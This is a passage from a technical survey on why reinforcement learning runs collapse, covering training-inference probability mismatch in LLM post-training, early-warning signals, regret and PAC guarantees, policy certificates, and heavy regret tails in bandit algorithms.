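Keeping entropy high is not a safe way to prevent collapse, so a guarantee cannot rely on it. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (cited earlier as *What Broke & Why*), Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The next two versions had the opposite problem, an entropy explosion, in which the model's choices become close to random. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that in the experiments without correct answers, more random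 answers at the start made collapse more likely.

### When two programs disagree about a token

Generating answers takes a large share of the time in reinforcement learning for language models, so developers use one program, such as vLLM, to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates. Both programs load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, a discrepancy called the *training-inference mismatch*.

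The two programs get different results because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The two programs order billions of such operations differently.

For most tokens the effect is tiny. It can be much larger in *mixture-of-experts* models, which pass each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which changes the calculation. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that disagreements in an ordinary model stayed close to zero, about as large as rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were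 very large, and these grew more extreme as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

A few such tokens can be enough to cause a failure. *LongCat-Next* (2026), the Meituan LongCat Team's report on a model that handles text, images and sound, found that severe disagreement on a few tokens, or even one, frequently made a whole answer collapse during training on image understanding. The generating program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave it about 0.01. The average difference for the other tokens in the same answer was around 0.001. The training program would almost never have chosen that token, but every later token has to continue from it, so the rest of the answer becomes unreliable too. As these cases multiplied, entropy and gradient size rose and the reward fell.

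The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by

k = (probability in the training program) / (probability in the generating program).

For the LongCat token, k is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, so the correction almost removes that token from the update. The later tokens keep weights near 1, even though they follow text that the training program would hardly ever have produced. Yu and colleagues point out that token-level weights correct each token given the text before it, but do not correct the probability of that earlier text. This probably helps explain why two forms of importance sampling delayed the LongCat failure by only a few steps.

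Averaging k over the whole answer also hides the problem. If one token in 1,000 has k = 0.025 and the rest have k = 1, the geometric mean is 0.996. The LongCat Team instead compared the two probabilities token by token and filtered out data where they differed by more than a set threshold.

The opposite disagreement can let one token dominate an update. For example, if the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the training program gives it 0.4, then k = 40. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction raised their bound on the update's squared error more than twentyfold compared with no correction. Exact weights remove the systematic error but add noise, so developers cap them and accept some bias. Yu and colleagues set the cap at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training program's probability and λ is a chosen constant. With λ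 = 1, a token with p = 0.99 can get a weight of at most 1.01, and one with p = 0.1 at most 1.9. The method had the best average accuracy on all three models tested, but accuracy doesn't measure how often runs collapse.

### Is mismatch a fault to remove or a product of the training?

Researchers disagree about how to handle the mismatch between the probabilities of the generating and training programs, and some treat it as a numerical fault. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this view with VeXact, a generating program whose probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. In one comparison on a mixture-of-experts model, the run that used vLLM to generate text improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on separate mathematics problems fell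 from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the separate problems.

Mismatch can cause an update to change a token's probability in the wrong direction, for example by making a token less likely when it should have become more likely. Over the first ten steps of another run, this happened to 17.3% of tokens without VeXact and to none with it.

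Exact agreement slows text generation because it rules out some of the shortcuts that make generation fast. Measures that sacrifice less speed reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) summarises several that stabilised training in earlier work. One is to use FP16, a number format with finer rounding than the usual BF16. Another is to record which experts the generating program selects and use the same ones in the training program.

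Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that such fixes do not address the cause. In their runs on a four-billion-parameter model, the mismatch was small at first and grew sharply around step 300, when accuracy collapsed. The gradients grew noisier over the same period. When they cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed low. A pure rounding fault would not depend on the learning rate in this way. They suggest that training moves the model's weights into regions where small rounding differences have larger effects. They also report that higher precision did not prevent the collapse. Of the several forms of importance sampling they tried, only a token-level version with capped importance weights prevented it. The same kind of correction had only delayed the LongCat failure, so a remedy that works in one setup may fail in another.

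The two sets of results are compatible. Mismatch was the only difference between the runs in the VeXact comparison, so it was a cause of that collapse. Zhang and colleagues show that the size of the mismatch depends on how training changes the weights. A developer could therefore either remove the rounding differences or keep the updates small enough that those differences do not build up.

A lower learning rate is less clearly a cure. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which the program that generates training data receives new weights only every S updates, so much of the data comes from an older policy. The largest stable learning rate η was roughly proportional to 1/S, so if the generator gets new weights half as often, the developer has to cut that maximum rate by about half.

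Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Song and colleagues attribute this to the weights moving a fixed distance before a run collapses. When successive updates keep pointing the same way, an optimiser such as Adam moves the weights a distance nearly proportional to η with each update. After a certain total distance, the weights leave the region where updates based on old data are reliable. With a lower learning rate, the weights take more updates to leave that region, so the run collapses later.

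If this rule applied to the runs of Zhang and colleagues, a collapse at step 300 with η = 10⁻⁶ would move to step 3,000 with η = 10⁻⁷. Only a run well beyond 3,000 steps could show whether the lower rate prevented the collapse or just delayed it. Zhang and colleagues argue that their slower run was not just a slowed-down version of the faster one, because its progress surged around step 1,500 instead of rising evenly. The rule also may not carry over, because old weights and rounding differences are different problems. Still, a long period of rising reward at a low learning rate does not prove that a run is stable.

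### Which warning signs came before collapse

A useful alarm must go off early enough to act on, and must not go off in healthy runs. The second condition is easy to neglect. In the experiment described earlier, Search-R1 collapsed in nine of ten runs by step 1,000, so an alarm that went off in every run would have been right 90% of the time.

Several popular warning signals appear too late or not at all. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes a GRPO run whose training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps. During this decline, the usual estimates of KL divergence, which measures how far an update has moved the policy's probabilities, stayed almost flat, and gradient size jumped only later. The run partly recovered, then fell again after step 1,610 and was near zero by step 1,665. The first fall in reward was a far earlier warning of this final crash than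 either KL divergence or gradient size.

Zhang and colleagues also got no advance warning from mismatch, which rose at the same time as accuracy fell. Song and colleagues considered the similarity between successive gradients, which can rise before a failure. Their analysis implies that this rise may come only shortly before the failure, and that low similarity does not show that a run is safe.

The reward can also rise while the model gets worse. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To catch this, a developer needs a separate test whose score is not used in training. When the reward rises and the test score falls, Verma advises looking first at the separate components of the reward and at the model's behavior.

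Zhang and colleagues found an earlier sign in the length of the answers. In both models they trained, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, which in the smaller model was about 200 steps before the collapse. A link to collapse is plausible because they prove that the error from mismatch is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length allows up to nine times the error. But longer answers can also mean that a model has learned to reason more carefully. With only two models, both of which showed the jump, we can't tell how often it occurs in runs that would have stayed healthy.

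Their response to the alarm is to lower the learning rate gradually. The rate stays at its initial value for about 1.8 times as many steps as the jump took to appear, then halves at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of that value. This stabilised both models. A false alarm would slow a healthy run down, which is less harmful than stopping at every alarm and possibly throwing away a good run.

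Wang did count false alarms for a warning rule based on the analysis of failed groups. The rule flagged all three collapses in runs set aside for testing, 13 to 73 steps ahead, and at most one of eleven runs that stayed healthy. These are the best figures here, but the samples are small. By the methods described earlier, the rule could still miss up to 63% of collapses, and one false alarm in eleven is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 36%.

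Even if the observed rates were exact, the value of an alarm would depend on how common collapse is. Suppose 5 of 100 runs collapse, and the rule flags all five along with one in eleven of the other 95. It raises about 14 alarms, of which nine are false.

The lead time matters because changing the settings cannot reverse some collapses. Once Wang's models had reached the failed state, no change Wang tried brought them back, so a developer would have to return to a checkpoint saved before the decline. The only schedule that avoided the failed state withdrew the extra reward early, while performance was still improving.

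## What the standard theoretical guarantees promise about one run

Thirty successful runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%. A proof can rule out more, because it covers every future run of a particular algorithm in every environment that meets the proof's assumptions. The standard theorems limit how much reward a run loses, how many bad episodes it contains, or how bad each episode can be, but under each theorem a single run can still go wrong in some way.

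Most of these theorems concern *tabular* problems, in which a computer can list every state and action. There are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and a run has K episodes. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a return lies between 0 and H. The algorithm may change its policy before every episode. The *optimality gap* Δₖ is the performance of the best possible policy minus the performance of the policy used in episode k, and the regret is the sum of these gaps:

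R(K) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K.

The gaps compare expected returns, so an unlucky episode with an optimal policy adds nothing to the regret. Nobody can observe the gaps during a run, because that would require knowing the optimal policy's expected return.

### Small regret on average, or with high probability

A bound on *expected regret* states that, for every environment of the given size,

E[R(K)] ≤ F(S, A, H, K),

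where E is the average over all runs of the algorithm and F is a formula known in advance. In a useful bound, F grows more slowly than K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Suppose an erratic procedure produces a perfect policy in 99 runs out of 100 and a policy that earns nothing in the other one. A steady procedure always produces a policy that earns 95% of the best possible return. For simplicity, each run uses its policy from the first episode to the last. The erratic procedure has lower expected regret because it loses 1% of the reward on average, while the steady one loses 5%. A developer who has only one run and cannot accept a worthless policy should still choose the steady one.

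A *high-probability regret bound* includes a failure probability δ. For every environment of the given size and a δ chosen before the run,

P(R(K) > F(S, A, H, K, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ.

This guarantee applies to single runs, but it excludes a fraction δ of them. With δ = 0.01, the erratic procedure satisfies the strictest possible bound, F = 0, although one run in 100 earns nothing. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that for any bound of this kind, some algorithm satisfies it in some environment while its expected regret grows in proportion to K.

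### How 7,070 worthless episodes fit within a good bound

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proved a high-probability bound for an algorithm called UCBVI. UCBVI counts what has followed each action in each state. Before every episode, it uses these counts to estimate the value of each action, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then takes the action with the highest total. Researchers call this approach *optimism* because an action keeps a high total until there is enough data to show that it is bad.

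For long runs, the bound is of order H√(SAK), ignoring constants and logarithms. This matches a known lower limit, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order in every environment of the same size. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10-step episodes and a million episodes, the formula gives

10 × √(10 × 5 × 1,000,000) ≈ 70,700.

If the best policy earns the maximum return of 10, an episode that earns nothing adds 10 to the regret. The bound therefore allows about 7,070 such episodes, or 0.7% of the run, and they can come at any point. A run could be optimal for 992,930 episodes, then collapse and earn nothing for the last 7,070. It would still satisfy the bound, but the developer would be left with a worthless policy.

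If 70,700 bounds the expected regret instead, it also limits how often a whole run can be worthless, with a regret of 10 million. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches c times its mean with a probability of at most 1/c, so at most 0.7% of runs can be that bad. The bound still allows every run to end with a collapse of 7,070 episodes.

A developer who has saved all million policies can avoid the problem of timing by choosing one at random. If the regret is at most 70,700, at most 7.1% of the episodes had a gap of 1 or more, so the chosen policy has at most a 7.1% chance of being that far below the best.

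These numbers are generous to the theory because they leave out the constants. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reduced the constants and obtained the following bound for the better of two versions of the algorithm:

R(K) ≤ 24eL√(HSAT) + 616eH²S²AL² + 4e√(H²TL).

Here T = KH is the total number of steps and L = ln(5HSAT/δ). In the example with δ = 0.01, L is about 28.5, the first term is about 132 million, and the second is about 68 billion. The run cannot lose more than 10 million, so either term alone makes the bound vacuous. With the same δ, the full bound drops below the maximum possible loss only after about 14 billion episodes.

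The algorithm does much better in practice than its bound. On RiverSwim, a small test problem in which a swimmer must swim against a current, Drago and colleagues found that the loss per episode clearly shrank over time. Their smaller bonuses also cut the regret by a factor of 1.87.

### Counting the bad episodes

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes, N_ε, in which the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. For every environment of the given size, and for an ε and δ chosen in advance,

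P(N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ.

The bad episodes can again come at any time. The policy may also never improve beyond the tolerance ε. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill point out that many PAC algorithms deliberately stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the PAC guarantee that applies to the returned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best possible performance after at most N(ε, δ) episodes. This is close to what a developer with one run wants, because if failure means falling more than ε below the best possible performance, the probability of a failed run is at most δ. But the threshold is relative, so a policy can meet it and still be useless if even the best policy performs poorly.

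According to the survey, the optimal number of episodes is of order SAH³/ε² when the environment's behaviour can differ between the steps of an episode. In the example, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 50,000 episodes for a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the maximum return) and five million for a tolerance of 0.1.

*Uniform-PAC* requires the limit to hold for all tolerances at once:

P(there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ))) ≤ δ.

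An algorithm can no longer use a slightly suboptimal policy forever, because that policy's gap would exceed some smaller tolerance in infinitely many episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gaps therefore shrink to zero, and the number of worthless episodes has a fixed limit however long the run is. Under the regret bound, by contrast, a run 100 times as long may contain ten times as many worthless episodes, or about 70,700 in the example.

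The table applies these guarantees to the two invented procedures, with a tolerance of 5% of the best return.

| Guarantee | Erratic procedure | Steady procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret grows more slowly than K | No | No |
| Regret grows more slowly than K, δ = 0.01 | Yes | No |
| Regret grows more slowly than K, δ = 0.001 | No | No |
| PAC, δ = 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| PAC, δ = 0.001 | No | Yes |
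| Uniform-PAC, δ = 0.01 | Yes | No |
| Uniform-PAC, δ = 0.001 | No | No |

Only PAC with a small δ favours the steady procedure. Uniform-PAC is mathematically stronger, but at δ = 0.01 the procedure with the worthless run satisfies it and the one that always reaches 95% does not.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill also prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small tolerances and an expected regret that always grows more slowly than K. For example, an algorithm choosing between two slot machines can make only finitely many mistakes if it eventually stops trying the machine that looks worse. But there is a small chance that this machine is actually better and had an unlucky start, in which case the run loses reward in every later round. The only way to avoid this is to keep returning to the machine that looks worse, which means occasional bad rounds forever.

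### Ruling out a late collapse

None of these guarantees prevents a bad policy late in a run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the gap in each episode separately:

P(for every k, Δₖ ≤ F(δ, k)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The bound is useful when F shrinks as k grows, at best in proportion to 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run that satisfies the bound cannot return to a very bad policy once F is small.

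Optimistic algorithms cannot achieve this best rate, because their bonuses can bring them back to poor actions late in the run. Liu and colleagues instead use elimination: their algorithm permanently discards every policy that the data show to be too poor. For tabular problems, it starts with a list of all A^(SH) deterministic policies. The small example has 5¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, so no computer could run the algorithm on it.

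The limit is also loose. It is of order √(S³AH⁵/k). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 22 in the example after a million episodes, though the gap can be at most 10, and it falls to 1 only after 500 million episodes. The result proves that a guarantee against late collapse is possible, but it does not provide a practical method.

### A certificate before every episode

The per-episode bounds from the medical example take a different approach, in which the algorithm may still use a bad policy but has to give a warning first. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues require it to output three things before episode k: its policy πₖ, an interval Iₖ for that policy's performance, and a limit εₖ on its optimality gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold for every k:

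performance of πₖ lies in Iₖ, and Δₖ ≤ εₖ.

An algorithm could satisfy this by always giving the interval from 0 to H. The definition therefore also limits either the sum of the εₖ or the number of times they exceed any given value.

Their tabular algorithm, ORLC, computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for each action in each state. It starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards:

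optimistic value = estimated reward + average optimistic value of the next state + margin

pessimistic value = estimated reward + average pessimistic value of the next state − margin

The margin shrinks as the algorithm gathers data on the action. ORLC clips values to the possible range, and its policy takes the action with the highest optimistic value. The optimistic value of the starting state is an upper bound on the best policy's return, and the pessimistic value is a lower bound on the current policy's return, so the difference between them is a valid εₖ.

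Suppose there are only two actions and each episode lasts one step. The algorithm has tried action A 400 times, with an average reward of 0.60 and a margin of 0.05, and action B 25 times, with an average of 0.50 and a margin of 0.20. B has the higher optimistic value, 0.70 against 0.65, so the algorithm explores B. The certificate it gives beforehand is wide, with performance between 0.30 and 0.70 and a gap of at most 0.40. Suppose that after 100 trials in total, B still averages 0.50 and its margin has halved to 0.10. Its optimistic value is now 0.60, so the algorithm returns to A, and the limit on the gap drops to 0.10.

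The Hoeffding bound from the first section would not be valid here, because the algorithm chose its policy using the same data. ORLC's proof instead bounds the errors in all the estimates at once by dividing δ among them. In the example with 10 states, each possible error gets δ/4,700. The margins depend on δ through a logarithm, so this division widens them only moderately.

Dann and colleagues tested a version of the method that uses background information, such as a patient's history. In a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, they made rare cases common after two million episodes. The policy's optimality gap and the certificates both rose sharply. The correlation between the two was 0.94, although the algorithm could not observe the gap.

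In a second simulation, with one-step episodes, the correlation was 0.88. When the certificate exceeded 0.2, the true gap exceeded 0.2 in just over 42% of cases, so intervening at that threshold would have been unnecessary more than half the time. In a third simulation, with 100 actions and no background information, the certificates still predicted occasional drops caused by exploration, which a check for unfamiliar cases would have missed.

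Such a certificate is available before the episode begins, so an operator can use it to decide whether to deploy the policy. A hospital might use the policy only if the lower end of Iₖ is above the success rate of its current treatment, and otherwise leave the decision to a doctor. A small εₖ is not enough, because it shows only that the policy is close to the best one available. An operator who often intervenes prevents the algorithm from collecting data that would narrow the certificates, so the algorithm may have to continue learning in a simulator or a supervised trial.

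Certificates also help a developer choose a policy at the end of a run. If the εₖ of a million episodes add up to at most 70,700, the smallest is at most 0.0707, and the developer can keep the policy from that episode. A regret bound of 70,700 implies that the run used a policy this good at some point, but does not identify it. A certificate covers only expected return, so a certified policy can still have a bad episode. These certificates require no separate episodes, unlike those from test rollouts.

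### Two runs that return the same policy

*Replicability* concerns the difference between runs. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a definition that Impagliazzo and colleagues introduced in 2022. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every environment it covers,

P(policy from data D₁ and seed r ≠ policy from data D₂ and seed r) ≤ ρ.

The two runs share the seed r but collect their data independently. One way to make them agree is to round each estimate to a grid whose position depends on the shared seed. Suppose the runs estimate the same value as 0.612 and 0.618, and the grid spacing is 0.1. The chance that a rounding boundary falls between the estimates is 0.006/0.1, or 6%. Otherwise both runs continue with the same rounded number.

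A replicable algorithm can return the same bad policy on every run. For example, a program that ignores its data and always returns a policy that makes the robot fall over is perfectly replicable. The definition in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for algorithms that learn from a simulator, does not require the policy to be good. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore combines replicability with a PAC guarantee that the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

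Replicability does not limit how often runs fail, as the erratic procedure shows. If its failures depend only on the seed, two runs with the same seed are either both perfect or both worthless, so ρ = 0. If they depend only on the data, the probability that exactly one of the two runs fails is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. In both cases, one run in 100 is worthless. Replicability is still useful to a developer who has tested the policy from one run, because the probability that this policy is good and a second run with the same seed returns a different one is at most ρ.

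### Where the guarantees stop applying

The tabular bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for most modern applications. The walking robot's state, for example, consists of 24 numbers. Dividing each into only ten ranges would give 10²⁴ states, far more than any run could visit.

Other theorems replace the number of states with a measure of the problem's structure. If the rewards and the environment's behaviour are linear in d known features, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a rate of order d³H⁴/ε². With 20 features, 10 steps and a tolerance of 1, the formula gives 80 million episodes. Theorems for more general functions usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true value function is in the set of functions the algorithm can represent. Many also need *Bellman completeness*, meaning that computing values one step further back from any function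 in that set gives another function in the set.

According to the survey, completeness can rarely be verified in advance. If it fails, small errors accumulate over the steps of an episode, and the algorithm can appear to converge while settling on a poor policy. The survey recommends testing for this on separate data and warns against applying the linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network. It lists as an open problem uniform-PAC guarantees for very large networks under conditions that could be confirmed from data. The theorems also apply only to specific algorithms, such as UCBVI and ORLC, so they do not cover a DQN or GRPO run.

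The proofs also assume a stationary environment, in which the outcome probabilities for a given state and action never change. The change in the certificate experiment did not violate this assumption, because only the mix of cases changed and the algorithm could see which case it had. If a treatment stopped working for every patient, the old data would be misleading and a narrow certificate could be false.

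Finally, the high-probability guarantees do not cover the fraction δ of runs in which they fail. Such a run may lose all its reward, and its certificates may be wrong with no sign of the error. Choosing a smaller δ increases the bound only slightly. For UCBVI, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the leading term by about a third. But the user has to choose δ before the run, and Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) note in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting bound describes only a single point of the regret distribution, not how quickly larger losses become less likely.

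## Why algorithms tuned for the average have rare disastrous runs

The *regret tail* is the probability that regret exceeds x, as a function of x. If the tail falls like exp(−x), very large regret is practically impossible, but if it falls like 1/x, regret ten times as large is only ten times as rare. In the simplest learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, the algorithms with the lowest possible average regret often have a 1/x tail.

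### The simplest learning problem

A bandit algorithm chooses one of several slot machines, or *arms*, to pull at each of T steps. Its goal is to maximize total reward. Each pull gives a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, which the algorithm does not know. This is reinforcement learning with one state and one-step episodes. An arm's *gap* is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. A run's *regret* is the sum, over all arms, of the arm's gap times the number of times it was pulled.

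If two arms have normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and 0, the gap Δ is 0.1. Pulling the worse arm a million times would then give a regret of 100,000.

No algorithm can avoid the worse arm entirely, because it has to find out which arm is worse. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on the average cost of finding out. It applies to every algorithm whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class, which excludes a program that always pulls the first arm. For the two normal arms, the minimum expected regret for large T is

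2 ln T / Δ,

or about 276 for a million pulls. One algorithm that reaches this minimum is KL-UCB. For normal rewards with variance 1, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is how many of them were of that arm. The second term is an exploration bonus, which grows slowly while the algorithm ignores an arm. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm *optimised* if it reaches the minimum exactly, including the constant.

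Most runs of such an algorithm are unremarkable. An earlier result by the same two researchers implies that regret in the example varies around 276 with a standard deviation of about 105. Their theorem on the tail concerns the exceptions. If N is the number of pulls of the second-best arm, then for every optimised algorithm

ln P(N > x) / ln x → −1 as T grows,

for all x from a small power of T up to almost T itself. On a logarithmic scale, the probability of a regret above x is therefore 1/x. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude. In the example, the chance that the worse arm takes up most of a run is around one in a million. The theorem needs a condition on the rewards, which normal distributions meet and which is easier to state once the mechanism is clear.

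### A few unlucky rewards and a long wait

Suppose the better arm starts badly. After n pulls, its average reward is D below the worse arm's true mean. The algorithm switches to the worse arm and soon estimates that arm's mean accurately. It returns to the better arm only when the bonus makes up the difference, so when √(2 ln t / n) exceeds D. That happens at about

t = exp(nD²/2).

The start itself requires n rewards whose average is D + Δ below their true mean. For normal rewards with variance 1, the chance of this is about exp(−n(D + Δ)²/2). Writing x for the length of the wait, the chance becomes

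x^(−(D + Δ)²/D²) = x^(−(1 + Δ/D)²).

The exponent tends to −1 as D grows. The table shows several ways to cause a wait of 10,000 pulls in the example.

| Shortfall D | Unlucky pulls n | Exponent | Approximate chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,842 | −4.00 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 74 | −1.44 | 2 in a million |
| 1 | 18 | −1.21 | 14 in a million |
| 2 | 5 | −1.10 | 39 in a million |
| 4 | 1 | −1.05 | 63 in a million |

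The formula overstates most of these chances by a factor of about ten, but many combinations of n and D can cause the same wait. A few terrible rewards are much more likely to cause it than a long series of mildly disappointing ones.

The argument so far uses KL-UCB's bonus, but Fan and Glynn prove the result for every optimised algorithm. They imagine a second problem in which the first arm's mean really is D below the other's. To reach the minimum regret there, the algorithm may pull the first arm only about 2 ln T / D² times. It can distinguish the two problems only by the rewards from those few pulls. In the original problem, n such rewards occur by bad luck with probability about exp(−n(D + Δ)²/2). Substituting n = 2 ln T / D² gives T to the power −(1 + Δ/D)², as before. Mean regret grows only like ln T, so by Markov's inequality the tail cannot be heavier than 1/x.

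The opposite mistake, overestimating the worse arm, contributes little to the risk of large regret, because the algorithm keeps pulling the arm it overestimates and each pull corrects the estimate. Large regret would require a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, and the probability of that is exponentially small. A run spends most of its time on the third-best arm only if both better arms start badly, so under the same condition KL-UCB's tail for that arm has an exponent of −2.

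Fan and Glynn also prove that when a run has large regret, the worse arm's average reward is close to its true mean. An operator watching such a run would see normal rewards from that arm and could not tell from them that a better arm exists.

### Why the mean hides the tail

The mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail. If the tail is exactly 1/x from 1 to T, that range contributes

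∫₁ᵀ (1/x) dx = ln T,

which is only 13.8 for T = 1,000,000. Every tenfold range contributes the same amount, 2.3, so losses between 100,000 and 1,000,000 add no more to the mean than losses between 1 and 10. For comparison, an exponential distribution with a mean of 13.8 exceeds 1,000 with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³², whereas the 1/x tail exceeds it once in 1,000 runs.

Squaring the regret gives large losses more weight. With the same tail, the mean of the squared regret is about 2T, or two million, so the standard deviation is about 1,400, a hundred times the mean regret. Fan and Glynn show that for any p above 1, the mean of regret to the power p grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). Minimising the average therefore does not control the variance. An experiment with 100 runs would probably not reveal the problem, since it has only a 1% chance of including a run with a regret above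 10,000.

### When the 1/x tail applies

The condition on the rewards concerns how easily an algorithm can tell two arms apart. Let d(z, z′) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one reward from an arm with mean z helps, on average, to distinguish it from an arm with mean z′. The theorem requires that for any two possible means z₁ > z₂,

the lowest value of d(z, z₁) / d(z, z₂) over all z below z₂ is 1

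Strictly, the ratio may only come arbitrarily close to 1. Fan and Glynn call this *discrimination equivalence*. For normal rewards the ratio is (D + Δ)²/D², which approaches 1 as D grows, so a bad enough start is almost as unlikely for an arm with the lower mean as for one with the higher mean.

The condition also holds for the family of distributions built from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. It fails when the lowest possible reward has a positive probability, as when an answer either passes or fails a test. The worst start over n pulls is then n failures in a row, which has probability 0.5ⁿ for an arm with a 50% pass rate and 0.6ⁿ for one with a 40% pass rate. The ratio of the logarithms of 0.5 and 0.6 is 1.36, so KL-UCB's tail falls like x^(−1.36). Simulations with 5,000 pulls agreed with this exponent.

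This improvement is modest, and it nearly disappears when the two best arms are close. With pass rates of 50% and 49%, for example, the exponent is −1.03. Every class of rewards studied includes problems whose tails are arbitrarily close to 1/x.

These results assume that the rewards come from a family of distributions in which only the mean is unknown. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) removes that assumption. It analyses a generalisation of KL-UCB that needs only a broad restriction on the rewards, such as a known range, and proves that the algorithm attains the lowest possible expected regret for that class of rewards. The tail of the algorithm's regret is never heavier than 1/x on the logarithmic scale.

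They also show that discrimination equivalence fails for two widely used classes: all reward distributions on a known interval, and all those for which a moment higher than the mean has a known upper bound. One counterexample is a better arm that always pays exactly 1. It cannot have an unlucky start, so the argument for a 1/x tail does not apply. One such pair of arms breaks the condition for the whole class, but other pairs in the class may still have tails close to 1/x.

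For these two classes, the proven upper and lower bounds on the tail do not match. Panda and Agrawal give the exact exponent when the rewards can take only a finite set of known values, such as ratings from one to five. They know of no class that meets the condition other than the examples in the original work.

### Wrong assumptions about the rewards

KL-UCB's bonus depends on the assumed variance of the rewards. If the designer assumes a variance of σ² but the true variance is σ₀², the wait after an unlucky start depends on σ², while the chance of that start depends on σ₀². The calculation above then gives a tail exponent of −σ²/σ₀².

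If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is −1/2. In a run of a million pulls, the chance of losing most of the available reward rises from around one in a million to around one in a thousand, and expected regret grows roughly like √T instead of ln T. Even the slightest underestimate makes expected regret grow like a power of T in the limit, as Fan and Glynn stress, but a small error does little harm in runs of ordinary length. If the true variance is 10% above the assumed one, the power is about 0.09, and a million to the power 0.09 is only 3.5.

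Dependence between successive rewards can be worse. Suppose an arm's rewards have the assumed variance, but each reward carries over a fraction β of the previous one's deviation from the mean. The tail exponent is then at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.5 that is −1/3, so about 1% of million-pull runs would lose most of the available reward. A bad start is more likely because one low reward tends to be followed by others.

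### Buying a lighter tail with more exploration

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to make the algorithm explore 1 + b times as much, where the designer chooses b. In the example, the bonus becomes √(2(1 + b) ln t / n). An unlucky start is as likely as before, but the algorithm recovers sooner because the wait is now exp(nD²/(2(1 + b))). With b = 1, a wait that would have lasted a million pulls lasts about 1,000. The tail exponent becomes −(1 + b).

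Increasing exploration by a factor of 1 + b multiplies expected regret by the same factor. Doubling exploration raises expected regret from 276 to 553 and lowers the chance of a nearly total loss from around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can achieve this tail across the class with lower expected regret. The extra exploration also helps when the assumed variance is too low, since expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

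Such a tail still falls only like a power of x. To get an exponentially light tail, the algorithm must test the arm that looks worse many more times. The chance that n tests all give misleading results is roughly exp(−cn), where c depends on the problem. If n grows like ln T, that chance falls like a power of T, and if n grows like T^β, it falls like exp(−cT^β). But when the arm really is worse, every test adds to the regret.

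*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out the best possible tradeoff between expected regret and the tail of the regret distribution. It allows expected regret to grow like T^β on any fixed problem and like T^α on the hardest problem for each T. The table gives the best achievable tails, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | T known in advance | T unknown |
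|---|---|---|
| One fixed problem | exp(−T^β) | exp(−x^β) |
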